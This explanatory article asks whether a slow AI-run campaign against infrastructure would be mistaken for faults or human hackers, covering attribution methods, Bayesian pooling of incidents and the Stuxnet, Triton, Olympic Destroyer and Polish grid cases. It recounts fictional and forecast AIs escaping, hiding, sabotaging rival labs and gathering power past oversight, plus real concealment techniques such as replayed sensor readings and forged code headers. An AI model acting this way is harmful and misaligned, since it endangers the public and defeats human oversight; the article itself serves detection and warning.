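# Would a gradual AI attack on infrastructure be blamed on human hackers or ordinary faults?

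## Gradual attacks, attribution and warning

A gradual AI attack on infrastructure is a hypothetical campaign in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system degrades power, water, communications or computing services through a long series of small, separate acts of interference, each of which could pass for an ordinary incident. Nobody has documented such a campaign. People who study AI risk are interested in it because of the confusion it might cause. Utilities would keep repairing faults, police would keep looking for extortionists, and governments might accuse one another, and for months nobody would be trying to stop the AI system responsible.

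Whether events would go that way depends largely on attribution, which means establishing what caused an incident such as an outage or a break-in and who, if anyone, is responsible. Misattribution is settling on the wrong cause or the wrong culprit. An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. In an AI-run attack, such an agent chooses and carries out the steps. An undirected AI attack is an AI-run attack that no person ordered.

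### The scenario

Over eight months in a hypothetical region, a pumping station's controller goes offline twice, and a bad configuration file takes down a mobile network for an afternoon. A substation breaker opens and engineers can't reproduce the cause, and the cooling in a data centre trips on a mild day. Each event has a separate repair ticket and insurer, and often a separate regulator. The total cost is large, but the losses on any single day don't stand out.

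*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise involving a simultaneous global cyberattack. A strike like that on the same targets would do its damage in hours and leave little doubt that an attack was under way. It would also put investigators from every site in touch with one another the same day. If the same acts were spread over months, they would be investigated separately.

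Keeping up dozens of small intrusions for most of a year takes a great deal of skilled labour, which is one reason to doubt that human attackers would attempt it. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists expected. He argues that the main constraint is a shortage of experts, which AI agents will ease. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states would design autonomous cyber weapons to target infrastructure because they already value threats to electricity, fuel and water as a means of coercion. They add that, because such a weapon is software, it can copy itself and needs no fuel or ammunition once its owners lose control of it.

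In this literature, "gradual" can also describe a loss of human influence or control that involves no sabotage. Dubber and Lazar contrast the sudden escape of a superintelligent system with "gradual disempowerment", the idea that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government without any hostile act. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, likewise expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. A gradual attack would be similarly slow but would involve hostile acts, so support for these ideas is not automatically support for the idea of a gradual attack.

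### Who gets the blame in the stories

Who would take the blame has been explored further in fiction than in analysis. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an experimental model escapes from a company's servers and spreads across the internet within a week. People blame familiar culprits for what it does. The researcher who trained it loses money in a cryptocurrency that the AI has drained, and blames "some blackhat" (a criminal hacker). People shrug off theories linking the uproar among security experts to a new botnet (a network of hijacked machines), because bored teenagers are always hacking major companies. When a national laboratory's supercomputer is wrecked amid bomb threats, a manifesto and a drone attack, firefighters and soldiers respond to what they think is environmental terrorism. The manifesto appears to be a false flag,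 meaning evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work. No one connects the hacks and the strange loads on cloud computers with the botnet until Wednesday.

Branwen's AI considers lying low for years or decades, which would improve its chances if nobody had noticed its escape. It moves fast because it cannot be sure the escape went unnoticed.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a more gradual attack, according to SuperSummary's study guide. An AI called Sable spends months gathering money and helpers, then sabotages rival AI companies by corrupting their training runs and introducing subtle flaws into chips. A human virologist is later blamed for an engineered plague. When police arrest him, he protests that his AI suggested a beneficial virus, but the logs contain repeated warnings from the model against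 the plan.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story. The only hack in it that anyone attributes is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which the Americans correctly blame on China. The dangerous AI in the later chapters entrenches itself through good advice and office politics rather than by sabotaging power grids, because officials keep giving it what furthers its goals.

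So none of the three stories contains the full scenario of a gradual AI attack on infrastructure that is blamed on human hackers or ordinary faults. In Branwen's story, people blame the wrong cause, but the attack is fast. Sable's sabotage is slow, but it is aimed at competitors. The AI in *AI 2027* is the most patient of the three, but it carries out hardly any attack that investigators could attribute. In any case, stories are evidence of what people have thought of, and little evidence of how investigators would behave.

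### How people establish a cause

When an alarm signals an outage, control-room staff isolate the failed part and restore service, often before anyone knows why it failed. Restoring service can destroy evidence, since rebooting a controller may wipe data that would have explained the failure. Engineers then arrange the surviving records chronologically. Protective relays store the currents and voltages around the time of a trip. The industrial control system (the computers that run equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers) logs events and commands, and the maintenance system lists recent changes. The engineers look for a sequence of events that explains the failure, test the suspect part, and enter a cause on a form.

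Investigators stop when they find a sufficient cause. This is sensible, since a criminal inquiry into every burnt-out motor would be impractical, but it means they would miss a gradual attack. Once they find that a pump failed because of a worn bearing, for example, they don't ask why the bearing wore out early.

Investigators begin attributing a cyberattack only once somebody suspects an intrusion. They copy disks and network logs, reconstruct how the intruder got in and moved about, and compare the intruder's tools, servers, working hours and habits with those of groups they have followed before. Governments can also draw on intercepted messages and informants. "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, 2015) divides the work into a technical level (how the attack was done), an operational level (what the attack was and what sort of attacker it implies) and a strategic level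 (who is responsible and why). Certainty tends to fall from the technical level to the strategic. The final attribution is a judgement with a degree of confidence attached, and whether to publish it is a political decision.

Much of attribution consists of comparing an intrusion with the profiles of known attackers, and an AI acting without human direction would not have one. An investigator who finds no match will be tempted to blame the most similar human group. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws up profiles of an AI outside human control. It uses the Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis, a common scheme that describes every intrusion by its adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. The researchers believe this is the first formal use of such a scheme for a non-human attacker. They say they could not test the profiles on real incidents, because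 none had been confirmed as of June 2026.

### Four questions

"Was it an AI attack?" combines four questions that need different evidence: whether the disruption was deliberate, whether a machine chose the steps, whether a person ordered it, and whose system it was. The hypothetical events below show that the answers can combine in many ways.

| Event | Aimed at disruption? | Did a machine choose the steps? | Did a person order it? | Whose AI system? |
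|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pump bearing wears out | No | No | No | None |
| Extortionists break in by hand | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| A state unit sets an AI agent on a water utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | The state's, or a company's model that the unit rents or steals |
| A military agent goes on attacking after its owners lose control | Yes | Yes | Not these attacks | The state's |
| A company's agent gets out of its test environment and disrupts a grid operator | Perhaps | Yes | No | The company's |
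| A maintenance agent deletes the wrong database | No | Yes | The maintenance, not the damage | The utility's or its supplier's |

Physical and software evidence can establish whether interference was deliberate, as when an engineer finds a command that no maintenance task required. Showing that a machine was responsible requires evidence about behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues list continuous activity at an inhuman pace among their twelve observable traces, but give it a low value because it is easy to mimic. They rate two other traces higher: over-thoroughness, where the intruder does far more than the task needs, and great sophistication spent on a trivial goal.

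Neither of those traces reveals much about whether a person gave the order. An agent working for a criminal may type the same commands as an agent working for nobody, and the victim never sees the instruction that distinguishes them. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, already say the boundary between AI-assisted and autonomous operations is blurring. A state could blur it deliberately with the military agents Dubber and Lazar describe, by building a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates without human input if an enemy cuts the leadership off. The attack would then happen without anyone ordering it, although someone would have ordered the system built, perhaps years before.

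The company that trained a model may have records of what the model did on the company's own systems, but it has none for a copy that runs elsewhere. Traces of different models can also overlap. In tests for RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made inside a target. If this happened in a real attack, forensic examiners would find both models' work in one intrusion. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) expects even AI agents that can act alone only for short periods to make attribution harder.

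### Why a fault, a criminal or a state comes to mind first

An ordinary fault is the natural first guess for an outage because most outages are ordinary faults. Telecom operators in the European Union must report serious incidents, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, compiles the reports. In its *Telecom Security Incidents 2021*, system failures were the largest class of incidents. Human error accounted for 23 per cent and malicious actions for 8 per cent.

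When there are signs of an intruder, criminals are a likely explanation, since extortion is a simple motive. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2023 counted 2,825 complaints of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, including 1,193 from organisations in critical infrastructure.

A state becomes the more likely suspect when an intruder stays for a long time and demands nothing. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. When Axios asked experts about a future AI-enabled attack, they thought first of water and electricity, and former defence secretary Leon Panetta imagined adversaries using AI to get deep into such systems and cut the power. A utility that finds a quiet, competent intruder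 and no ransom note would have good reason to suspect China or Russia, but an AI acting without human direction might look the same.

These figures are a few years old, and they can't be combined into a single table of odds because one set counts reported outages and the other counts complaints. They also record only what people concluded about the cause. Sabotage that passed for a system failure is counted as a system failure, which helps to justify the same conclusion next time. Base rates are therefore useful for a first guess about a single incident, but they are a poor guide to how often careful saboteurs have succeeded. There is hardly any base rate for undirected AI attacks on infrastructure.

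### Signals, noise and false alarms

A warning failure occurs when there are signs of danger but the people who could act do not recognise the danger in time. The classic study is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), on the Japanese attack of December 1941. She used "signal" for a clue that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading clues around it. In her account, American officials had plenty of signals but far more noise, and the two were easy to tell apart only in hindsight.

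At Pearl Harbor, one officer mistook the attack for ordinary air traffic, and another had prepared for the wrong attacker. On the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu reported a large flight of aircraft approaching, and the officer who took the call reasonably assumed that it was a group of American bombers due from California. Ten days earlier, Washington had warned its commanders of war. General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, believed the warning but understood the danger as sabotage by local residents. His men parked their aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them, which made them easier for the Japanese to bomb.

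The political scientist Richard Betts argued in "Analysis, War, and Decision" (1978) that the worst intelligence failures are seldom made by the people who gather information and more often by the leaders who must decide how to act on it. He also thought that no reform would eliminate these failures, because each remedy has drawbacks. If analysts warn more readily, they will also raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore them. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 against an Egyptian attack that did not come, which made it easier to discount the signs of the real attack in October.

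False alarms would be a serious problem for infrastructure, where odd events happen daily. A grid operator who treated every unexplained breaker trip as a possible AI attack would, as far as anyone knows, have been wrong every time so far. *AI 2027* describes a similar effect, in which the public remembers earlier alarms about AI that came to nothing and dismisses those who warn that the AI is gathering power.

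Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have adapted "indications and warning", a method used by intelligence services, to AI. They list seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and distinguish these theoretical signs from indications, which are documented cases. The documented cases are used to set a warning level. At level 1 the behaviour appears only in research settings; level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 3 several incidents with a consistent pattern, and level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm. The method is well suited to AI systems that people are already watching, but it could miss a gradual campaign, because an incident can raise the level only after somebody has recognised that an AI was involved. If forty sabotaged pumps were recorded as ordinary maintenance problems, the level would not change.

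### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows what is lost when each incident stays in its own file. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that, before anyone looks at the evidence, the chance that an AI is behind a series of incidents is 1 in 1,000. In odds, that is 1 to 999. Suppose also that each incident leaves a trace, say a burst of commands faster than a technician could type, and that this trace is three times as likely if an AI is responsible as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then says:

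odds after the evidence = odds before × 3, once for every incident with the trace.

A utility that has seen one incident multiplies the odds only once. They become 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3 per cent, so it is sensible to close the ticket. Ten utilities can each reason this way correctly, but someone who held all ten files would multiply the odds ten times and reach a much higher probability.

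| Incidents pooled | Odds that an AI is responsible | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 729 to 999 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 999 | 69% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% |

The tenth file contains no stronger evidence than the first. The change comes entirely from combining the files, and Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that currently combines network, financial and institutional evidence to watch for AI outside human control.

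The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single cause accounts for either all ten incidents or none of them. The second is that the traces are independent given the cause, so once the cause is known, finding the trace at one site doesn't make it more likely at another. If all ten utilities bought the same faulty logging software, and it records bursts of commands that were never sent, then ten traces provide about as much evidence as one and the probability goes back to 0.3 per cent.

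An analyst can also overestimate the probability of an AI attack by counting only the incidents that show the trace. Suppose the trace appears in 60 per cent of AI-caused incidents and 20 per cent of others. Each incident with the trace still triples the odds of an AI cause, but each incident without it halves them, because the trace is missing from 40 per cent of AI-caused incidents and 80 per cent of others. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and five of ten incidents show the trace, the odds become 243 ÷ 32, or about 7.6, to 999, which is a probability of less than 1 per cent. An analyst who counted only the five incidents with the trace would have arrived at 20 per cent.

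Even when people pool their evidence honestly, nobody may act on it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a company's researchers notice several anomalies in their most advanced model. Each can be explained on its own, but the researchers see that together they suggest the model is working against its makers. The oversight committee finds the evidence inconclusive and votes six to four to carry on.

A harder limit, which better organisation does not remove, is that people use AI agents too. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, hacker groups from Iran and China are using AI to scale up attacks, some of them on critical infrastructure, and criminals can do the same. The earlier calculation compared an undirected AI with all other causes combined. Suppose instead that the starting probabilities are 1 in 1,000 for an undirected AI, 10 in 1,000 for criminals with AI agents, and 989 in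 1,000 for everything else. Both kinds of AI-run attack produce the same fast bursts of commands, so both get the same factor of three per incident. After ten incidents the odds are 59,049 to 590,490 to 989, or about 9 per cent for the undirected AI, 91 per cent for the criminals and 0.15 per cent for other causes.

Pooling the incidents makes it almost certain that a machine was involved, but the odds still favor criminals over an undirected AI by ten to one, as they did before. A thousand more incidents with the same trace would not change those odds, because both leave it equally often. Changing them would take evidence that one leaves more often than the other, such as a ransom demand, a payment that somebody collects, or a person's instructions in the model developer's records.

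## Stuxnet and Triton: sabotage taken for equipment failure

The closest real precedents for sabotage that passes as a fault are Stuxnet and Triton, both of which people planned and ran. Stuxnet was malware (hostile software) built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, and versions of it circulated from 2007 or earlier until its discovery in 2010. In 2017, intruders planted the Triton malware in the safety equipment of a Saudi petrochemical plant, where engineers reportedly treated the first shutdown as a mechanical problem. Analysts later recovered the code in both cases, so researchers can compare what plant staff could see with what was happening.

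### How Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The centrifuges at Natanz were IR-1s, an obsolete European design. They were linked in groups of 164 called cascades, with 18 cascades to a module. The security consultant Ralph Langner writes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably and compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke.

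The plant had a protection system to cope with the breakage. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves sealed it off, and technicians could replace it while the others kept spinning. Sealed-off machines showed up as grey dots on the control-room screens, and the dots are visible even in the official press photographs of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008. Staff had dealt with broken centrifuges for years, so another one gave them no reason for alarm.

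The early version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the centrifuges. It took over the controllers that worked the valves and placed itself between the sensors and the plant's own program. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reconstructs the sequence. The code first waited around 30 days for enrichment to reach a steady state. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, by Langner's count, and replayed them in a loop to the operators' screens and the automatic alarms. Meanwhile it closed valves in six cascades so that gas could enter but not leave, which raised the pressure on the rotors. After a couple of hours it reset itself and began waiting again.

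If the pressure had kept rising, the gas would have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. Langner points out that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead, the code monitored the centrifuges and stopped the attack before this happened. Langner thinks the aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. An engineer who took apart one of those centrifuges a few weeks later would have found a broken rotor, like many others in the plant, and nothing to connect it with an odd event in the valves.

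A later version, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It drove them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute towards 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it took fifty minutes to slow them almost to a stop and bring them back up to speed. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass can break it.

Operators would have seen normal readings during this attack too, because the malware suspended the controller's usual program, which then stopped updating the stored speeds. Any display that used those speeds would have kept showing the old values. The rotors normally turn at a constant speed, so operators would have expected an unchanging reading. Checking the controller's code would not have helped, because Stuxnet hid its changes, as Symantec explained in its February 2011 dossier. Staff might have heard the attack, though. Langner remarks that the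 sound of 164 centrifuges slowing down and speeding up again would have been obvious to an experienced person who took off their ear protection.

### How outsiders found it

As far as the public record shows, nobody discovered Stuxnet by investigating the broken centrifuges. On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported a program that spread through an unpatched flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. This later version of Stuxnet had by then been spreading for about a year, since Symantec's earliest sample of it dates from June 2009. In August 2010 Symantec reported that the program could alter industrial controllers and hide the changes. Langner's team announced on 16 September that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe this. By the end of September Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers,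 some 60 per cent of them in Iran.

The early version went unrecognised for far longer. Somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. It looked much like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers, except that it lacked a copyright notice and licence terms. Symantec's researchers had identified it by February 2013, more than five years later. Clues in the later code had led them to look for earlier versions.

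The attackers exposed themselves by how they delivered the later version. The early version travelled only in infected project files, for instance on a USB stick. In 2009 they added ways for the malware to copy itself from machine to machine, and by 2010 it also used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate driver software. Langner suspects that they had lost their way of getting it directly onto the computers of people who worked at the plant. Antivirus researchers, who had no interest in centrifuges, noticed the malware because of these additions.

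### How many centrifuges broke

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. It comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a preliminary assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. They inferred the number from International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports, since the agency's inspectors regularly counted the cascades at Natanz. The worst problems were in a module called A26.

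| Date of count | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Eleven cascades contain 1,804 centrifuges, but not every machine in a disconnected cascade need have broken, and the estimate is correspondingly lower.

Even so, a loss of 1,000 was well above normal. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year. In early November 2009, two modules had 5,904 centrifuges, in 36 cascades, that were enriching or under vacuum. At 10 per cent a year, about 150 of them would break in three months. If the 1,000 failed within three months, that was nearly seven times the usual rate.

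An abnormal failure rate is evidence of a problem but does not identify the cause. A26 might have contained a batch of badly made centrifuges. Albright and colleagues doubted this, because it would not explain why the machines took so long to fail, but they did not rule it out. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the types of frequency converter (the device that sets a motor's speed) that Stuxnet searched for. In favour of sabotage, they found that one of the speeds written into the code matched the normal speed of the IR-1 almost exactly, and another was close to the maximum its rotor could bear. However, the number of cascades enriching uranium in A26 was already falling by August 2009, only weeks after the first known infection by the later version. Albright and colleagues thought the malware could have needed months to reach the plant's controllers, so some of the early trouble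 may have had ordinary causes.

In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security called Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" for the damage but said that questions remained. By October 2011, it was stating as fact that the malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011). Langner was more cautious in 2013, writing that nobody knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

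People also disagree about how much the losses mattered. Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, and Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. Enriched uranium production rose in the same quarter that the centrifuges seem to have broken. According to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), hundreds of new machines soon arrived to replace the lost ones. Langner nevertheless estimates that the campaign set Iran back two years. He counts the engineers' frustration as part of the effect, since the attack made them feel they didn't understand their own equipment.

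All these estimates rest on the code and inspectors' counts, not on records the engineers at Natanz made of the cause at the time. The engineers probably blamed wear or poor manufacture, but that is an inference. They had some reason to suspect foreign interference, because an intelligence service had reportedly sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey. But a former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010 and followed his findings from abroad.

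### Triton: two shutdowns in one summer

First-hand accounts describe the mistaken diagnosis in the Triton case, although the people involved dispute them. Petro Rabigh is a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Its safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric and sold under the name Triconex, automatically halt the process when they detect dangerous conditions. On a Saturday in June 2017, during Ramadan, one of them took part of the plant offline. E&E News reports that everything had seemed to be working normally.

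*Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (Dark Reading, 2019) covers a talk by Julian Gutmanis, who later helped investigate the attack. He said Schneider's staff took logs and diagnostics from the controller, checked it mechanically, studied the data in their laboratory and dealt with what they believed was a mechanical fault. The plant then resumed operating.

Schneider disputes this. The company says it was not on site in June, and that the plant's owner removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. Disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory, so Schneider could test only whether they still performed their safety function. It found that they did and sent them back.

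On either account, the specialists examined the controller but not the computers around it. Nobody seems to have searched the engineering workstations (the computers used to program the controllers) or looked for unusual traffic between the office network and the plant. Gutmanis says the intruders ran their programs several more times between June and July.

E&E News dates the second shutdown to the evening of 4 August, though Dark Reading gives 7 August. Control-room staff again saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. This time the owner suspected a cyberattack, and Schneider says one of its local engineers responded within four hours. Investigators looked beyond the controllers and found unexplained signals passing between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company and part-owner of the plant, then found the malware,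 and the number of infected controllers eventually came to six. Gutmanis said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas.

The intruders probably hadn't meant to shut anything down. The controllers' redundant processors compare their code, and the shutdown followed when a comparison failed. The security firm FireEye, quoted in Packet Storm's *Hackers use Triton malware to shut down plant, industrial systems*, says this produced a diagnostic failure message about the main processor. So even in August, the equipment's first message suggested a technical fault. According to an article reposted by InfoSec News, a flaw in the intruders' code also caused the June shutdown.

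The belief that this was a fault lasted about two months, and naming a culprit took much longer. Staff first feared a malicious insider. Then suspicion fell on Iran, partly because a hacking group with ties to its government had probed the plant's networks. In October 2018, sixteen months after the first shutdown, FireEye said it had "high confidence" that a state-owned research institute in Moscow had supported the operation, but conceded that it had no specific evidence that the institute built the malware.

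### Why the first investigation stopped

When a controller trips, the plant calls in controller specialists. They have good tests for telling a sound part from a faulty one, but a part that someone has tampered with can pass them all. If Gutmanis is right, the specialists found a plausible mechanical explanation and had no reason to look further. If Schneider is right, they found no explanation, the plant kept running because the parts were sound, and the incident was closed unexplained.

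The way companies divide the work makes early closure more likely. The engineering department is usually responsible for safety controllers, while a separate security team watches the computer networks. At Petro Rabigh, antivirus software had flagged Mimikatz, a tool that intruders use to steal passwords, and someone had logged in remotely from the office network to the engineering workstations. It is unclear how many of these traces existed by June, but Rob Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, says the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014. An engineer examining a tripped controller would not normally read the antivirus log, and the security team might never hear that the controller had tripped.

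There may have been similar evidence at Natanz. If the plant used the Siemens monitoring software that Stuxnet infected, which is uncertain, the infected computers would have sent the controllers a request every five seconds for data that did not belong there. Langner says that anyone who analysed this traffic thoroughly would have realised within hours that something was wrong, but that the engineers would first have needed some clue that the trouble lay in the rotor speeds. A search for an intruder can be quick, but engineers who find a cracked rotor have no obvious reason to start one.

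A second, larger shutdown at the same plant led Petro Rabigh to suspect sabotage. In a gradual campaign against many companies, each might suffer only one incident. Each would then be in the same position as Petro Rabigh after the June shutdown, when the controller had passed its tests and the plant was running again.

### How far the comparison goes

Stuxnet's makers seem to have wanted the damage to pass for wear, but the engineers' conclusions are not public. In the Triton attack on Petro Rabigh, a participant has described the wrong diagnosis, but the attackers were trying to stay hidden and had not planned a shutdown. The Saudi case is the more troubling precedent for a gradual AI attack, because the shutdown was mistaken for a fault even though the attackers had not tried to make it look like one.

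Both operations relied on people who knew their targets in great detail. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas. Triton's makers tailored their code to the exact model and software version of the plant's controllers but still caused shutdowns by accident. An AI agent without that preparation would probably make more mistakes, and each mistake would be another chance to catch it.

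Other targets may be easier, however. Langner argues that attackers don't need such precision against ordinary infrastructure, because power plants and substations use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so a technique that works on one will work on many. AI agents could also supply some of the expertise, as Sulmeyer expects. But few utilities are as used to breakage as Natanz was, and a water company whose pumps rarely fail would notice a run of failures sooner.

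Stuxnet also ran for a time with nobody in control of it. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider cut the malware off from its makers' servers, and Langner found nothing in the code that would have let its makers remove it from controllers already infected. This shows that sabotage can continue inside a plant with no live operator for investigators to trace, although people, not an AI, had written all of Stuxnet's steps in advance.

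Both operations are known only because their makers made mistakes, so any list of known cases will leave out the most careful attackers. Two known cases would suggest about two undiscovered ones if investigators eventually find half of all such sabotage, and about eighteen if they find only a tenth, but there is no way to tell from these two cases which fraction is closer to the truth. Langner thinks the early version of Stuxnet might never have come to light without the more conspicuous version that followed, even though a copy had been in a public malware collection since 2007.

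## Olympic Destroyer, Poland's power grid and the Illinois water pump: naming the wrong party

Once investigators recognise an attack, they still have to identify the attacker. The attacker's tools, servers, working hours and apparent motive are indirect evidence, and any of them can mislead. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, points out that hackers build on one another's code, as ordinary programmers do, and that some copy a rival's features so that analysts will blame the rival.

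### Olympic Destroyer: a forged link to North Korea

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware began wiping computers connected with the Games. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, it hit the Pyeongchang2018.com network, the IT company Atos, two resort hotels and a software supplier to ski resorts. Security researchers called the malware Olympic Destroyer and soon disagreed about who was behind it. Some suspected Russia, whose athletes were under a ban because of state-sponsored doping, as Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* recounts, while others blamed China or North Korea.

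The evidence against North Korea was in the wiper, the part of the malware that destroys files. Kaspersky, a Moscow-based security company with access to an infected hotel server, compared the wiper with programs from Bluenoroff. Bluenoroff is a branch of the Lazarus group, which researchers link to North Korea. Both overwrote files with zeroes in blocks of 4,096 bytes. Kaspersky gave this little weight because the Bluenoroff version also renamed each file before deleting it. A second match looked much stronger. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record, called the Rich header, to the programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many pieces of the program each one made. The Olympic wiper had the same Rich header as a Bluenoroff program, so the same people had apparently built both on the same set-up.

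Kaspersky's researchers tested this by checking the header against the rest of the program. The header described a small program with three C++ source files, built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only the 2010 version produces. When the researchers rebuilt the wiper's code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from a Bluenoroff file into the wiper.

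Another copy of the wiper had a header that appeared to be genuine. Somebody in France uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its timestamp was about an hour and forty minutes after the attack on the hotels. Kaspersky suspects that the attackers built this copy in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

Exposing the forgery took about four weeks. Kaspersky noticed the match on 13 February, thought it "too good to be true" and did not publicly connect the attack with any group. The findings it published in March discredited the best evidence against North Korea but offered little evidence against anyone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* mentions that the attackers used a privacy service and a hosting company that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before. Anyone can pay for such services, and Kaspersky left the attribution open.

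In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the US Department of Justice published charges against six Russians over a series of attacks by a different group, Sandworm. ESET, a Slovak security company, counts Olympic Destroyer among that group's attacks and says analysts usually identify Sandworm with Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Britain publicly blamed Russia on 19 October, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited research centre. The early clue about Sofacy had therefore led to the right country, but no one has shown that it led to the right group.

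### Poland: two Russian agencies

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, which lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. They also attacked a manufacturing company and tried to wipe the computers of a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers, but security software stopped the malware at the plant. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that everything pointed to groups "directly linked to the Russian services", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New DynoWiper Malware Used in Attempted Sandworm Attack on Polish Power Sector* (2026). Experts agreed that Russia was behind the attack but disagreed about which Russian group carried it out.

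ESET (2026) attributed the attack to Sandworm in January, with medium confidence. Its product had blocked the wiper, so it had good copies of the malware to study. The wiper resembled one that ESET had seen in Ukraine, which also skipped certain folders and treated large and small files differently. The attackers had spread the wiper through Group Policy, the Windows feature that lets an administrator change every computer on a network at once, as Sandworm often does. ESET also cited Sandworm's long record of attacking energy companies, and knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. However, Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by spying quietly or by disguising destruction as ransomware, and ESET could not see how the attackers had got in.

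Dragos, an industrial security firm, reached a similar conclusion. Its report *ELECTRUM* attributes the attack to the group of that name with moderate confidence. Dragos also holds the group responsible for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid and says it overlaps with Sandworm.

CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, had traced the attackers' network connections instead. It found that they had worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers, and it used commercial records of network traffic to find more devices like these. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026, concluded that this infrastructure overlapped with that of Static Tundra, a group also known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. Those names refer to hackers of Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and not to the GRU. The team had also compared the malware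 and considered its resemblance to Sandworm's earlier wipers too weak to count as evidence, but it could not say whether Sandworm had taken part. The link to Static Tundra had a weakness too, because nobody had publicly described a destructive attack by that group before.

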